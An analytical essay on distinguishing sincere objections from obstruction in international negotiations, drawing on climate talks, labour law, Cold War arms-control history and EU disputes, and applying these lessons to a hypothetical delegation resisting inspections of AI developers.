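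Agreement has not always settled a question. In Dubai in 2023, governments agreed on a "transition away from fossil fuels". Saudi Arabia then argued that this was only one option among several, according to e-mc2.gr's *$170,000 a minute*. A vague text leaves room for honest disagreement, but a party that disputes its meaning soon after agreeing to it probably never accepted the others' reading.

Simple counts of obstructive acts or interventions are less informative than they seem. Depledge and colleagues cite research by Morten Flisnes, who recorded 45 acts of Saudi obstruction in open meetings between 2012 and 2018. An analyst would need figures for other countries to know whether that is a lot. When governments approved the UN scientific panel's latest reports, Saudi delegates intervened 145 times on one summary, but India, the United States and China were also among the most vocal.

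The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol but kept attending meetings on it and sometimes blocked progress there. Industrialised countries resisted giving adaptation its own place in the climate talks and called for more studies. In 2005 they accepted a work programme, which De Pryck and colleagues regard, in hindsight, as a common way to delay action by agreeing to years of discussion. A delegation to AI talks that asks for a year to study leaks from inspections could also be trying to delay action.

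The diagnosis of Saudi Arabia convincingly describes its general approach, but it doesn't establish the motive behind every demand. Luomi (2009), in *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar*, lists compensation and technology among the country's aims, which suggests hard bargaining, but judges that it ultimately wanted to prevent an agreement. Donors would not pay, so nobody found out whether compensation would have ended its resistance. De Pryck co-wrote both reviews of obstruction, so their verdicts are not fully independent.

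Open opposition differs from obstruction on a pretext. At the Belém climate conference in November 2025, a Saudi delegate threatened to collapse the consensus if the deal targeted the country's oil industry, according to the advocacy group ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia actively undermines Cop30 deal* (2025). If the report is accurate, the delegate probably gave the real reason, so other governments could respond to it directly. They cannot do that when a delegation hides the same interest behind a complaint about translations.

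### How law separates hard bargaining from a sham

Courts and labour boards can't read a party's mind, but they have to decide whether it is negotiating sincerely. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, but neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession. An employer may therefore refuse a pay rise indefinitely, but it breaks the law if it only pretends to negotiate in order to avoid any agreement, a practice lawyers call surface bargaining.

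The National Labor Relations Board judges whether an employer is bargaining in good faith from its whole course of conduct, including what it does away from the table. The warning signs listed in the board's 1984 *Atlanta Hilton and Tower* decision include delaying tactics, unreasonable demands, arbitrary scheduling of meetings, sending negotiators without enough authority and withdrawing terms already agreed. They also include bypassing the union and changing working conditions unilaterally during talks. Several of these signs reappeared in the students' behaviour nearly thirty years later.

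Pressure alone does not prove bad faith. In 1960 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a union of insurance agents whose members had refused to write new business and disrupted the company's work during contract talks. The Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could not infer bad faith from these tactics alone, because economic pressure is part of bargaining. Likewise, a delegation that threatens to leave a conference may want better terms.

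The Court has been stricter about factual claims. In *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing* (1956), an employer said it could not afford the union's pay demand but refused to let the union check its finances. The Court upheld the board's finding of bad faith, reasoning that a claim important enough to make in bargaining is important enough to require some proof. It added that each case depends on its facts. The delegation in the inspection example has a better excuse than the employer, since full proof might cause the leak it fears.

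In another case, a union asked the H. K. Porter company to deduct members' dues from their wages. The company refused, saying it would not give the union aid and comfort. But it already deducted insurance and charitable contributions from wages, and it deducted union dues at some of its other plants. The board concluded that the company had raised the objection only to prevent a contract. As in the salmon dispute, inconsistent treatment of similar cases suggested that the objection was a pretext.

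The company still avoided the deduction. In 1970 the Supreme Court ruled that the board could order the company to bargain but could not impose a term it had refused. By then the dispute had lasted more than eight years. A party can benefit from a sham even after others identify it, especially when the party wants delay.

International law has a similar distinction. In the 1950s, France planned to generate electricity with water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees, which fed a river flowing into Spain. France promised to return the same amount of water before Spanish farmers needed it, but Spain argued that the project required its consent. An arbitral tribunal rejected Spain's argument in 1957 because requiring consent would have given Spain a veto over works on French territory.

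The tribunal did hold that the two countries had to negotiate in good faith. A government could breach that duty by breaking off talks without justification, delaying them abnormally, ignoring agreed procedures or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals and interests. France had not breached the duty. It rejected Spain's claim to a veto, but its plan took account of Spain's interest in the water.

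No tribunal supervises most talks about AI rules, and governments often have no legal duty to hold them. The legal cases are still useful because they distinguish refusing an agreement from refusing to engage with it. In the inspection talks, the delegation could praise all five drafts and still be negotiating in bad faith. It could also reject all five in good faith if it explained what was wrong with each and answered the replies.

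### Checking the innocent explanations

A slow reply may mean only that the delegation has to translate a draft, consult three ministries and wait for its engineers. The chair can ask which step is holding up the answer and when it will finish. The chair can also compare how quickly the delegation replies on other subjects. If it answers within a day when a proposal suits it but takes six weeks over any that would bring inspections closer, workload is a poor explanation for the delay.

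Delegates also often lack the authority to agree, sometimes because their government needs approval from parliament. It helps to ask about the limits of their mandate at the start, before anyone has made a concession. A government that wants a deal can then use the weeks between sessions to give its delegates new instructions or send someone who can decide. Lack of authority becomes a less convincing explanation if the delegation repeatedly arrives without a mandate for an item everyone knew would come up, or cites a new constraint each time the others accept the last one.

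A delegation may avoid the central issue because it doesn't yet know what inspectors would see, or because it fears that a detailed proposal would reveal weaknesses in its safeguards. It could still propose rules for storing inspectors' notes, or say which facts it needs before it can propose anything else. If it makes long statements about responsible innovation but offers no text on any part of the problem, its conduct becomes suspicious. Cooperative language alone is very weak evidence of good faith, because both polite and insincere delegates use it.

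Many points of order arise because a delegation can't keep up with the talks. De Pryck and colleagues explain that delegations from poorer countries are often small and short of lawyers and scientists. They struggle to follow parallel meetings, negotiate in English or keep going late into the night, so they have good reason to object when two important sessions overlap. To test whether the complaints are genuine, organisers can space out the meetings and circulate translations earlier, then see whether the complaints stop. They can also check whether the delegation still objects when a breach of procedure works in its favour.

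Linking two issues is a normal way to build a deal, since each side can concede on the one it cares about less. A delegation might, for example, accept inspections in return for access to advanced AI chips. This looks like hard bargaining if the delegation says how many chips it wants and makes concessions on inspections when others make them on chips. It looks more like obstruction if the delegation sets a condition it knows the others cannot meet, or replaces the condition once they come close to meeting it.

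A delegation that hardens its position near the end of negotiations is more suspicious, since sincere negotiators tend to concede more as time runs out. Some do toughen their demands to gain a little more, but they should still be able to name terms they would sign. The delegation may also have hardened its position because new tests revealed a worse leak or an election changed the government, in which case it can point to what changed. It should also be able to say what changed when it reopens a clause it had accepted.

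Several of these signs can share one cause. A delegation of two people, with no engineer and a distant ministry, may reply slowly, miss small meetings, lack authority and ask for more time, all in good faith. An analyst might count these as four signs of obstruction when they all result from a shortage of staff. Accumulating signs, as Glozman and colleagues recommend, is more persuasive when the signs have different causes or continue after someone has provided the missing help.

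Obstructors can also learn which signs others watch for. Diplomats who know that slow replies look suspicious can answer promptly, send a minister with full authority, and fill their messages with technical detail about inspections. Proposing a text that other governments might accept is much riskier for them, because it could lead to the agreement they want to block.

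## Offering to meet the objection and watching the reply

A delegation that wants to obstruct avoids proposing a text that others might accept, but the other governments can write one themselves. In this acceptance test, they offer the delegation a rule that solves the problem it raised and see whether it agrees, as a principled objector would.

### How to run the test

If a delegation says only that inspections are dangerous, the other governments don't know what to offer, so the chair has to ask the delegation to restate its objection as a condition. It might, for example, accept inspectors who work only in a guarded room and leave with test results but no notes. The chair should also ask whether the delegation has any other objections. A government can have two honest ones, such as the risk of leaks and the expense of hosting inspectors, and if it mentions only one at the start, it will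 look evasive when it raises the other.

The delegation should put its condition in writing. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban. He said an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. The two sides had no agreed text to settle the matter, and Khrushchev felt the Americans had misled him.

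A written condition can still be too vague to test. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe a compromise that neutral countries proposed in March 1962, under which international scientists would inspect a suspicious tremor at the invitation of the country where it happened. Washington thought this virtually obliged the country to invite them, while Moscow thought the country could refuse. The delegation's condition therefore has to cover awkward cases, such as the host closing the guarded room halfway through an inspection.

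The other governments then offer what the condition requires, add nothing the delegation is bound to dislike, and set a date for a reply. They should do this privately. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, studied three Cold War attempts at nuclear cooperation and advises officials not to negotiate in public. He warns that the temptation to blame an opponent for failure has often derailed talks. A government that plans to publish a refusal has a reason to write an offer the other side will refuse.

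If the delegation signs, it was probably not obstructing, even if its earlier conduct looked obstructive. Agreement "in principle" is much weaker evidence. In September 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said both superpowers could keep a small number of missiles during the early stages of disarmament, as Western governments wanted. When Western diplomats asked for details, a Soviet negotiator told them to accept the concept first.

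The delegation may instead ask for more of what it was offered, such as two guarded rooms or a longer notice period. That looks like hard bargaining, and a final offer will show whether it intends to settle. If the delegation doesn't reply, the chair can extend the deadline once. A government that wants its problem solved has good reason to answer, even if only to say that the offer isn't enough.

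An analyst can learn less from a refusal than from an acceptance because the offer may not solve the problem. The delegation's engineers might find that an inspector could still memorize what they see in a guarded room. Before drawing conclusions from a refusal, the other governments should ask independent experts whether the offer met the written condition. Legislators can use the test too. California's did so in 2025, when they passed a narrower AI safety bill after the governor had vetoed a broader one.

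### When a new objection follows

A new objection is the hardest reply to interpret. An obstructor needs one as soon as the other parties solve its first problem, but an honest government may also raise one because it has learnt something. The nuclear test-ban talks contain a good example of an honest new objection that looked like obstruction at the time.

In the summer of 1958 scientists from East and West agreed in Geneva on how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Their network would have 160 to 170 posts on land and ten on ships. Its weakness was underground testing. Each year it would record between 20 and 100 tremors that could be either earthquakes or explosions, all the size a five-kiloton bomb would cause. Political talks opened in October. In January 1959 the Americans announced that their latest underground tests in Nevada had produced smaller seismic signals than the scientists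 had expected. They now estimated that 1,500 tremors a year would go unidentified, so they wanted more monitoring posts, more inspections or both.

The Soviet Union doubted the Americans' motives and at first refused to reopen a settled question. Its suspicion was reasonable. According to Nogee (1960), in *The Diplomacy of Disarmament*, some in the American military believed that smaller warheads and missile defences depended on further testing. Soviet scientists later argued that the Americans had used inferior instruments and that their data actually showed the network to be better than expected.

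Several things still suggest that the revision was honest. The Americans could name the data behind it, and they could not have raised the problem earlier because the data came from tests they carried out after the Geneva scientists had reported. They also proposed a remedy: in March 1959 an American panel recommended putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. With improvements of this kind, the estimate of unidentified tremors fell from 1,500 to 300. Meanwhile the Western governments dropped a separate demand that had linked the length of the ban to progress on other weapons.

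The Americans later revised their position in the other direction too. In August 1962 Kennedy announced that new research would allow fewer inspections, and the American demand fell from 20 a year in 1960 to between eight and ten, then to seven. Some of that fall was ordinary bargaining, but a government that used seismology only as an excuse would have kept quiet about findings that allowed fewer inspections.

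If the delegation rejects the guarded room it asked for, an analyst can ask it the same questions. What has changed, and could the delegation have known about it when it wrote its condition? Is the new demand proportionate to the new fact, and does the delegation stand by what it has already conceded? If its engineers have discovered that test results alone reveal how they trained the model, they can demonstrate this on an old model and ask for less detailed results. If the delegation now objects that foreign inspectors are an affront to national dignity, it already knew that when it wrote its condition. One late objection of this kind may be an oversight or the work of a new minister, but a series of them is much harder to excuse.

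### May 1955: the Soviet Union says yes

In the spring of 1955 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada were discussing disarmament in a closed United Nations subcommittee. The Western governments wanted ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. The Soviet Union wanted every power to cut its forces by a third, which would have preserved the Soviet lead in manpower. The two sides also disagreed about when to abolish nuclear weapons and how to carry out inspections.

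On 10 May the Soviet Union accepted the Western troop ceilings, the Western timing for nuclear disarmament and a single inspection body. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said it all looked "too good to be true". The American delegate was "gratified" that Moscow had largely accepted Western ideas. Yet eight days later, over Soviet protests, the Western majority adjourned the talks until after a July summit of heads of government.

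At the summit, the Western leaders did not mention their earlier positions. President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower could photograph the other from the air. Khrushchev told him the idea was impractical and primarily propaganda, according to a National Security Council record (1955), and the Soviet Union rejected it in August. On 6 September, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, placed a "reservation" on every American position from before the summit. The following year, the United States rejected the troop ceiling it had once proposed and asked for a ceiling of 2.5 million.

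Evangelista bases his diagnosis of Deadlock, that Washington preferred no agreement, on American documents declassified later. The military's opposition was clear even before the Soviet offer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) called it "most unrealistic" to expect any disarmament agreement with Moscow that would not seriously harm American security. After the offer, the chiefs and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson each sent memoranda on disarmament policy, which the National Security Council discussed on 30 June. Evangelista did not get the full text of Wilson's until July 1989, because the Reagan administration had refused to release much of it in 1982. He argues that scholars who treat a state as a single actor miss this kind of domestic pressure. Their theories predict that one side's concession will encourage the other to respond in kind, which did not happen in 1955.

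Other writers doubt that the Soviet Union had really said yes. Nogee points out that its concession on troops depended on closing all military bases on foreign soil, which would have meant dissolving NATO. Pilat (1988), in *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*, regards Soviet proposals of the period as vague, unverifiable and designed to weaken the American nuclear advantage, though he allows that some may have been serious. If Fearon is right that Washington was holding out for better terms, the episode was hard bargaining.

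The objection about bases is strong for May but weaker for July. Clemens and Griffiths report that the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, dropped the demand about bases at the summit. He added another awkward demand, a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 troops for smaller powers, when NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000. The Western governments could have answered that they would sign if he withdrew the new limit and gave inspectors free access. That reply would have tested the Soviet position, but they never gave it.

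Inspection was a better reason to hesitate. The Soviet text gave inspectors access only to an agreed list of sites, and it conceded that a country could hide nuclear weapons from them. In September Western delegates called for more research into that difficulty. Western governments had been warning about hidden stockpiles for years, so by the standard of the seismic dispute this was not a new fact. They also knew about the problem when they made their own offer in March.

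The evidence therefore supports Evangelista's account of the American side, at least for the summer of 1955. It doesn't show that the Soviet Union would have let inspectors in. Both governments may have preferred no agreement, and Moscow may have found it easy to accept Western terms because it expected the West to retreat.

### The joker

Nogee's complaint about the bases is part of a wider theory of disarmament talks. He observed that each side offered plans with great popular appeal but put into each at least one feature, which he called the "joker", that the other side could not accept. When the other side rejected the plan, the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. Nogee and John Spanier developed the idea in their 1962 book *The Politics of Disarmament*.

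The theory explains how two sides can keep narrowing their differences without reaching agreement. In Nogee's account, they could move closer when one joker, a term the other side could not accept, was no longer useful and another was ready. In May 1955 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for equal one-third cuts but asked for the closure of foreign bases. In 1957 it accepted the new American ceiling of 2.5 million troops, but only if the Americans promised to cut to 1.5 million at the next stage. Nogee estimated that the United States needed at least 2 million troops to staff its overseas bases, so this condition would also have closed bases, but more slowly.

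The United States used jokers too. In June 1957 the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to international inspection of a ban on nuclear tests. Washington welcomed this in principle, then made a ban conditional on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, knowing that Moscow objected to inspection of the Soviet nuclear industry. It dropped the condition early in 1959. Nogee thought the pattern was clearer in Soviet proposals, because Moscow was more opposed than the West to disarmament under inspection.

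Nogee allowed that some unacceptable clauses were bargaining points rather than jokers (terms included to make the other side refuse), and that others reflected unfinished arguments inside a government. In *Memorandum of Conversation Between Stassen and John Foster Dulles*, Dulles, the US secretary of state, conceded that a Western disarmament package was probably weighted in the West's favour. He defended this because "it was necessary to have some ground to give in negotiation", and he thought the Russians did not expect the package to be the final position.

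The other side can offer to accept everything except the clause it objects to, which helps show whether the clause is padding, added to be traded away, or a joker, added to make the plan unacceptable. A hard bargainer will trade the clause for something, while a government with a serious reason for it can explain why the plan fails without it. The Baruch Plan, the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, contained a clause that is hard to justify this way. It would have removed the UN Security Council veto over punishing violators, although an earlier American draft had no such provision and Nogee considered it unnecessary to the system of control. Washington never offered to drop the clause, but Moscow rejected so much else in the plan that nobody found out whether Washington would have.

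The acceptance test can itself include a condition meant to make it fail. Suppose the other governments offer the guarded room but add a line requiring the delegation's country to open its military laboratories. The delegation will refuse, and the other governments will learn nothing about its objection to the leak. The delegation could do the same thing by asking for a guarded room "once all nuclear powers have accepted equivalent inspections of their weapons sites".

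### Counting inspections, then avoiding them

Each side in the test-ban talks had an objection the other could try to meet. The Americans feared that the Soviet Union would test secretly underground, and the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. In 1959 Khrushchev took up British prime minister Harold Macmillan's suggestion to allow a fixed number of inspections a year. The number could be small enough to limit spying but large enough to make cheating risky.

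The Western governments accepted the principle in February 1960. In July the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the West wanted twenty. By 1961 the Soviet Union was arguing that any international inspection would be espionage until all countries had disarmed, and it withdrew its offer. Khrushchev restored it in December 1962, saying he wanted to help Kennedy win support at home. Meanwhile, the United States was lowering the number it demanded.

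The narrowing gap suggests that both leaders wanted a deal by then, but the earlier Soviet changes do not look like honest revisions. Moscow's number went from three to none and back to three as its general relations with Washington changed, without any new discovery about earthquakes or spying. This is consistent with a government that really feared spying but would accept a little of it when it wanted a treaty.

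The West had also tested the Soviet fear of inspectors. On 3 September 1961 it proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, where each side could detect explosions from outside the other's territory, so no inspector would have entered the Soviet Union. Moscow rejected the proposal six days later because it allowed underground testing to continue. An analyst might have concluded that spying was never the real objection, especially as the Soviet Union had begun a new series of tests on 1 September.

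Yet in July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a treaty much like the one he had refused. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, so the parties didn't have to agree on the number of inspections. He first called for a non-aggression pact to be signed at the same time, which could have been a joker, a condition meant to make the other side refuse, but the treaty went ahead without one. Clemens and Griffiths count four Western offers of a limited ban between 1959 and 1962, before the Soviet Union agreed. They also note that each side sometimes proposed what the other wanted, but too early or too late.

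A refusal in the acceptance test may therefore not last. It reflects what a government wants when it replies, so the other governments should repeat a good offer once an election, a weapons programme or a crisis is over. The episode is also discouraging, because the negotiators met both objections by removing the part of the rule that caused them, and both powers went on testing underground. If governments dealt with the leak by exempting the largest AI models from inspection, the delegation might sign gladly, but its signature would be little evidence of whether it would accept inspections that mattered.

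### 1987: Washington gets the inspections it asked for

In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both superpowers give up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* explains that the Soviet Union had already deployed such missiles within reach of every European capital, while the United States and its allies had deployed no equivalent. Many observers assumed that some American officials liked the proposal because Moscow was sure to reject it. By 1987 a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was willing to accept it.

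The remaining issue was verification. In the spring of 1987 the United States asked for inspections on Soviet territory, including short-notice visits to places where it suspected hidden missiles. Officials and journalists called this demand "anywhere, anytime". Moscow had for decades called such inspection espionage, but now it said it would accept intrusive checks if they applied equally to American facilities, including private factories and bases in allied countries. In August Washington narrowed its demand. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December allowed inspectors to visit listed sites and keep watch outside one missile plant in each country, but gave them no general right to inspect other sites they found suspicious.

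American officials explained that the facts had changed. In July the Soviet Union had agreed to give up these missiles everywhere instead of keeping 100 warheads in Asia, and a complete ban is easier to check because a single missile proves a violation. By the standards of the seismic dispute, this is a good explanation, since the change was recent, public and relevant. But intelligence agencies, the armed forces and defence companies had also begun to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in American plants. Evangelista notes that the US Navy resisted intrusive checks on its cruise missiles for years afterwards.

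Both explanations are probably true, and neither makes the United States an obstructor, because it signed. McDonnell describes the result as the first agreement to dismantle an entire class of nuclear weapons. The Soviet reply showed that Washington had not fully considered what it would mean to be subject to its own demand. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) finds that the Reagan administration's arguments about weapons were similarly uneven. The administration stressed the stabilising features of new American systems and played down their growing ability to destroy Soviet forces, while emphasising the destabilising features of Soviet systems.

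Supporters of the AI inspection rule could easily repeat the mistake. A government that hosts several leading developers might demand full access to training records in every country, confident that rivals will refuse. If they agree, its own security service may be the next to object that inspections could leak dangerous information.

### 2001: an objection that no offer could meet

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories, receive visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chair's draft and said it could not support the text even with changes. It argued that the protocol would be unlikely to catch cheats and would put defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk.

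Fixing either complaint makes the other worse, because more thorough visits would catch more cheats but expose more secrets. A government might honestly believe that no version gets the balance right, since legitimate laboratories use the same equipment as weapons makers and a small laboratory is easy to hide. Or it might raise both complaints because no redraft can satisfy them both.

Supporters of the protocol suspected other motives. The drug industry had lobbied to limit visits, and American negotiators had helped to weaken the inspections that their government later called inadequate. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, some of which came close to what the convention forbids. The new Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control treaties. In December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and a conference to review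 the convention adjourned for a year.

The United States had said openly that it would not accept this approach, so it was not pretending to negotiate. It also proposed alternatives, including national laws against germ weapons and investigations through the United Nations. These proposals suggest some concern about the problem, but they would have put few new demands on American laboratories.

Nobody ran a test that might have settled whether Washington's objections were genuine. The other governments could have drafted two versions of the text, one with much stronger protection for secrets and one with much tougher inspections, and asked Washington which was closer to acceptable. A government worried about trade secrets should prefer the first, while one worried about cheating should prefer the second. If Washington rejected both for the same reason, or declined to compare them, the case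 for obstruction would be stronger. The same test would work on an AI delegation that calls inspections both useless and dangerous.

### What an offer costs

An offer can leave the other governments worse off even if the objector refuses it, because the objector may treat the concession as the starting point for the next round. In April 1961 the United States and Britain offered to reduce the number of monitoring posts on Soviet soil, extend a pause in small underground tests from 27 months to three years, and give the Soviet bloc equal numbers on the control commission. The Soviet Union had already withdrawn its consent to a single administrator, and in June it told the Western powers to accept its terms or merge the talks with negotiations on general disarmament.

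Suppose the other governments would gain 8 if the delegation signed in return for the inspection rule with a guarded room, and would lose 3 if it kept the concession without signing. If *p* is the chance that the delegation accepts, the offer is worth making when 8*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 3/11, about 27 per cent. If the governments make the offer conditional on signature and let it expire, they might lose only 0.5 from a refusal, and the threshold falls to 1/17, or about 6 per cent. The delegation has to believe the expiry date, though, because it will let this offer lapse if it expects a better one next month.

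Governments can also sound out an idea informally. In the summer of 1982, the chief American negotiator on intermediate-range missiles, Paul Nitze, went for a walk in the woods outside Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and explored a compromise. The conversation bound neither government, and both later turned the compromise down. An informal offer is easy to make because it doesn't commit the negotiator's government, but that also makes it a poor test, since it shows what a negotiator might accept when the decision belongs to his government.

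A government that bluffs with an offer takes a different risk, as Washington found in 1955 and 1987. If the delegation accepts the guarded room and the other governments then find they don't want inspectors in their own laboratories, they will have given evidence against themselves. Before making the offer, they should consult their security services, their developers and, where necessary, their parliaments. This takes time, which suits an obstructor, but governments cannot test the delegation with an offer they might reject themselves.

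An obstructor can bluff too, by accepting a text it expects never to take effect. Under a consensus rule, a delegation may accept because it expects a rival to block the text, and so gain a reputation for flexibility without conceding anything. It may also sign and rely on its parliament to refuse ratification. The other governments can make such a bluff harder by asking for a step that takes effect at once, such as admitting a trial inspection team to the guarded room before the treaty enters into force.

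## Objections in the name of sovereignty and equity

A trial inspection can show whether a guarded room protects a developer's secrets, but not whether foreigners have any right to enter the building. The delegation in the inspection example might stop talking about leaks and object instead that inspections violate its sovereignty, or that they are unfair because the countries proposing them have already built the best models. Measurement can't settle either objection, because the first is about who has the right to decide and the second is about who should carry a burden.

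Climate negotiators have detailed figures on who emitted what, but they still disagree about who owes what. In rankings that De Pryck and colleagues reproduce, India comes seventh for total emissions since 1850, third for emissions since 1990, and outside the top ten for emissions per person. All three rankings can be accurate. To choose between them, a government has to answer two disputed questions: whether countries should be held responsible for earlier generations' emissions, and whether every person has an equal claim to the atmosphere.

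Such objections are also hard to judge by the acceptance test, because there may be no version of the rule worth offering. A government that sincerely believes no international body should have authority over its companies will refuse every draft, as an obstructor would, even though its stated reason is real. The other governments can at least stop redrafting, because they face an open Deadlock rather than a pretext.

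### Four questions to ask

An analyst can first ask whether the objecting delegation proposes a version of the rule that serves the value it names, since an objection without a proposal gives other delegations nothing to accept. A delegation concerned about sovereignty could suggest using inspectors from neutral countries or having its own officials work beside foreign inspectors. A delegation concerned about fairness could ask inspectors to start with the countries that have the largest models.

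Delegations often make equity claims on behalf of others. When a delegation says that a rule would hurt developing countries, the claim can be checked against those countries' own statements and votes. Their support proves little if they depend on the objector for loans or weapons. Open disagreement is more damaging, because the objector then has to explain why it understands their interests better than they do.

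One test of a sovereignty objection is whether the objector applies the principle even against its own interests. Most governments invoke sovereignty when someone wants to inspect them, but fewer respect it when they want to inspect a rival. A delegation that refuses foreign inspectors but demands access to its neighbour's data centres is defending an advantage. Giving up that demand would be evidence of sincerity, because a delegation that only wanted an advantage would be less willing to lose the access.

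The remaining question is whether money, access or a vote would resolve the complaint. If so, the objection may still be sincere, just as an employee who cares about fairness will stop complaining about unfair pay once her employer pays her fairly. It matters more whether the request fits the complaint. Asking for help with the expense of hosting inspectors fits an objection about unequal burdens, while asking for a loan to build a port looks like hard bargaining. If nothing on offer would help, the objector may be obstructing or may hold a conviction it will not trade, and the best way to tell is whether it applies its principle consistently.

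### India, China and the principle of fair shares

The UN climate convention of 1992 contains a principle called "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". It means that all countries have to help limit climate change, but developed countries should take the lead. The Kyoto Protocol therefore set emission targets only for industrialised countries. The Paris Agreement later asked every country for a pledge but let each choose its own.

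India and China both defend the principle, and India has the stronger claim to it. De Pryck and colleagues consider India entitled to invoke it as a matter of climate justice because of its low income and low emissions per person. They find the claim less valid for China, which still presents itself as a developing country although it has the world's second-largest economy and the highest emissions. Because the principle refers to capabilities, a country that invokes it should do more as it grows richer. China has pledged to become carbon neutral by 2060, ten years before India. But the Climate Action Tracker, an independent scientific project, rated both countries' formal pledges "highly insufficient".

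De Pryck and colleagues cite a scholar who found that China's position on climate change rests partly on strongly held moral views about developed countries going first, and that economic growth, sovereignty and reluctance to act do not fully explain it. This suggests that equity is not just a cover for burning coal, and the finding is somewhat more credible because the chapter otherwise lists China among the major obstructionist countries. But it does not show how far China would follow if developed countries went first. Chinese delegates have also stressed scientific uncertainty about the irreversible effects of exceeding 1.5°C of warming, an argument with no obvious connection to fairness. An analyst should therefore accept that the conviction is real without assuming that it motivates every Chinese objection.

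India's conduct at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021 is a harder case. Governments thought they had agreed on a text calling for a "phase-out" of unabated coal power, which comes from plants that do not capture their emissions. At the last moment, India, backed by China, had the wording changed to "phase down". Chatham House's *Mining India's troubled history of coal and politics* (2021) reports that this infuriated island states threatened by rising seas, such as the Maldives. According to Scientific American's *Why India Defended Coal at the Close of the COP26 Climate Summit*, the Indian environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, asked how developing countries could promise to phase out coal while still dealing with poverty.

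India asked for a stronger text at COP26 a few days before its late change to the coal wording angered poorer countries, so the change may not have been the obstruction in the name of equity that it looks like. The Institute of Development Studies' *Why COP26 failed on fossil fuels* quotes India's call to phase out all fossil fuels, "particularly by the developed countries", and argues that a text naming only coal suited powerful, wealthy states. Other accounts say India asked for a phase-down of all fossil fuels, which is weaker but would still have covered oil and gas. DNA India's *COP26 India calls out inequity wrongly portrayed as obstructionist* points out in India's defence that the United States and China had already used "phase down" in a joint statement during the conference.

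India raised the idea again in Egypt in 2022. It told the conference presidency that the "selective singling out" of some sources had no scientific basis, according to The Wire's *India seeks COP27 deal to phase down all fossil fuels*. The proposal was concrete and served the value India named, because it would have spread the burden to countries that rely on oil and gas. It also had support among the countries most at risk from climate change. Mongabay-India's *Many nations join India's call to phase down all fossil fuels* (2022) predicted that the 39 members of the Alliance of Small Island States would back it. India is a large importer of fossil fuels, so the wider text would have affected it too.

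The proposal also had tactical advantages for India. A news report carried by AKIpress (2022) attributed it largely to India's wish not to be singled out for coal, and predicted that India would be suspected of trying to make progress harder to compare. Frans Timmermans, the EU's climate chief, told S&P Global that gas takes much longer to phase down than coal, so a combined target might slow coal closures. India could also expect oil exporters to resist it, including Saudi Arabia, a member of India's own negotiating group. Under a consensus rule, a country risks little by proposing a text that others will block.

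The European Union and Britain found a good way to separate these explanations by offering to support India's call as long as it did not slow the agreed phase-down of coal. India would have gained equal treatment of the three fuels and lost only the chance to use oil and gas as an excuse for keeping coal longer. But the conference's final text again named only coal, so India never had to agree to that condition. The evidence still suggests that the objection was largely sincere, because India twice asked for a broader rule when it could have asked for a weaker one.

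### How unpaid promises make refusal reasonable

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. They missed the target in 2020 and 2021. An equity objection is usually easy to make, even insincerely, but anyone can check whether developed countries kept this promise. The missed target also gives a sincere government a reason to reject an offer that looks generous, because the offer may not be honoured.

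Suppose accepting a rule costs a poor country 6, and richer countries promise to pay it 10 afterwards. If the chance that they pay is *p*, the country gains only when 10*p* is greater than 6, so *p* must be above 60 per cent. A government that remembers the missed target might put the chance at 50 per cent and refuse, even though the deal would leave it 4 ahead if the others kept their word. If the richer countries paid 4 at signature and promised the other 6 later, the country would gain when 4 + 6*p* is greater than 6, so any chance above one in three would be enough.

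A donor may conclude from the refusal that money was never the issue, when the country just doesn't expect to get any. A government that wants no rule can cite the same arrears as a broken promise, which nobody denies. De Pryck and colleagues make the related point that weak implementation of the Kyoto Protocol strengthened the argument that industrialised countries had not taken the lead. Other governments can remove the excuse by paying, and until they do, a refusal is poor evidence of obstruction.

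### When a single word blocks a text

Some objections concern a single term. In October 2020 the governments of the European Union were about to adopt joint conclusions on AI and fundamental rights. Poland objected to the mention of "gender equality" because, it said, "gender" does not appear in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The other governments refused to delete it. Germany, which held the EU Council presidency, issued the conclusions in the presidency's name, which did not require unanimity.

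In 2019 the United States threatened to veto a UN Security Council resolution on sexual violence in war because it read the phrase "sexual and reproductive health" as a euphemism for abortion. The other members removed the phrase, and the Council adopted the rest. The United States accepted the revised text, as a principled objector would.

Research on such disputes has found that some governments rank a few values, such as the traditional family, so high that they will sacrifice an otherwise acceptable agreement to defend them. They look for the same vocabulary in texts on health care, disability and foreign policy. A few months after the AI dispute, Poland and Hungary opposed similar wording in an EU foreign policy plan. This consistency suggests that Poland cared about the word and was not looking for a way to stop rules on AI. Obstruction would be a more likely explanation if Poland had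 raised the issue only when AI was on the agenda.

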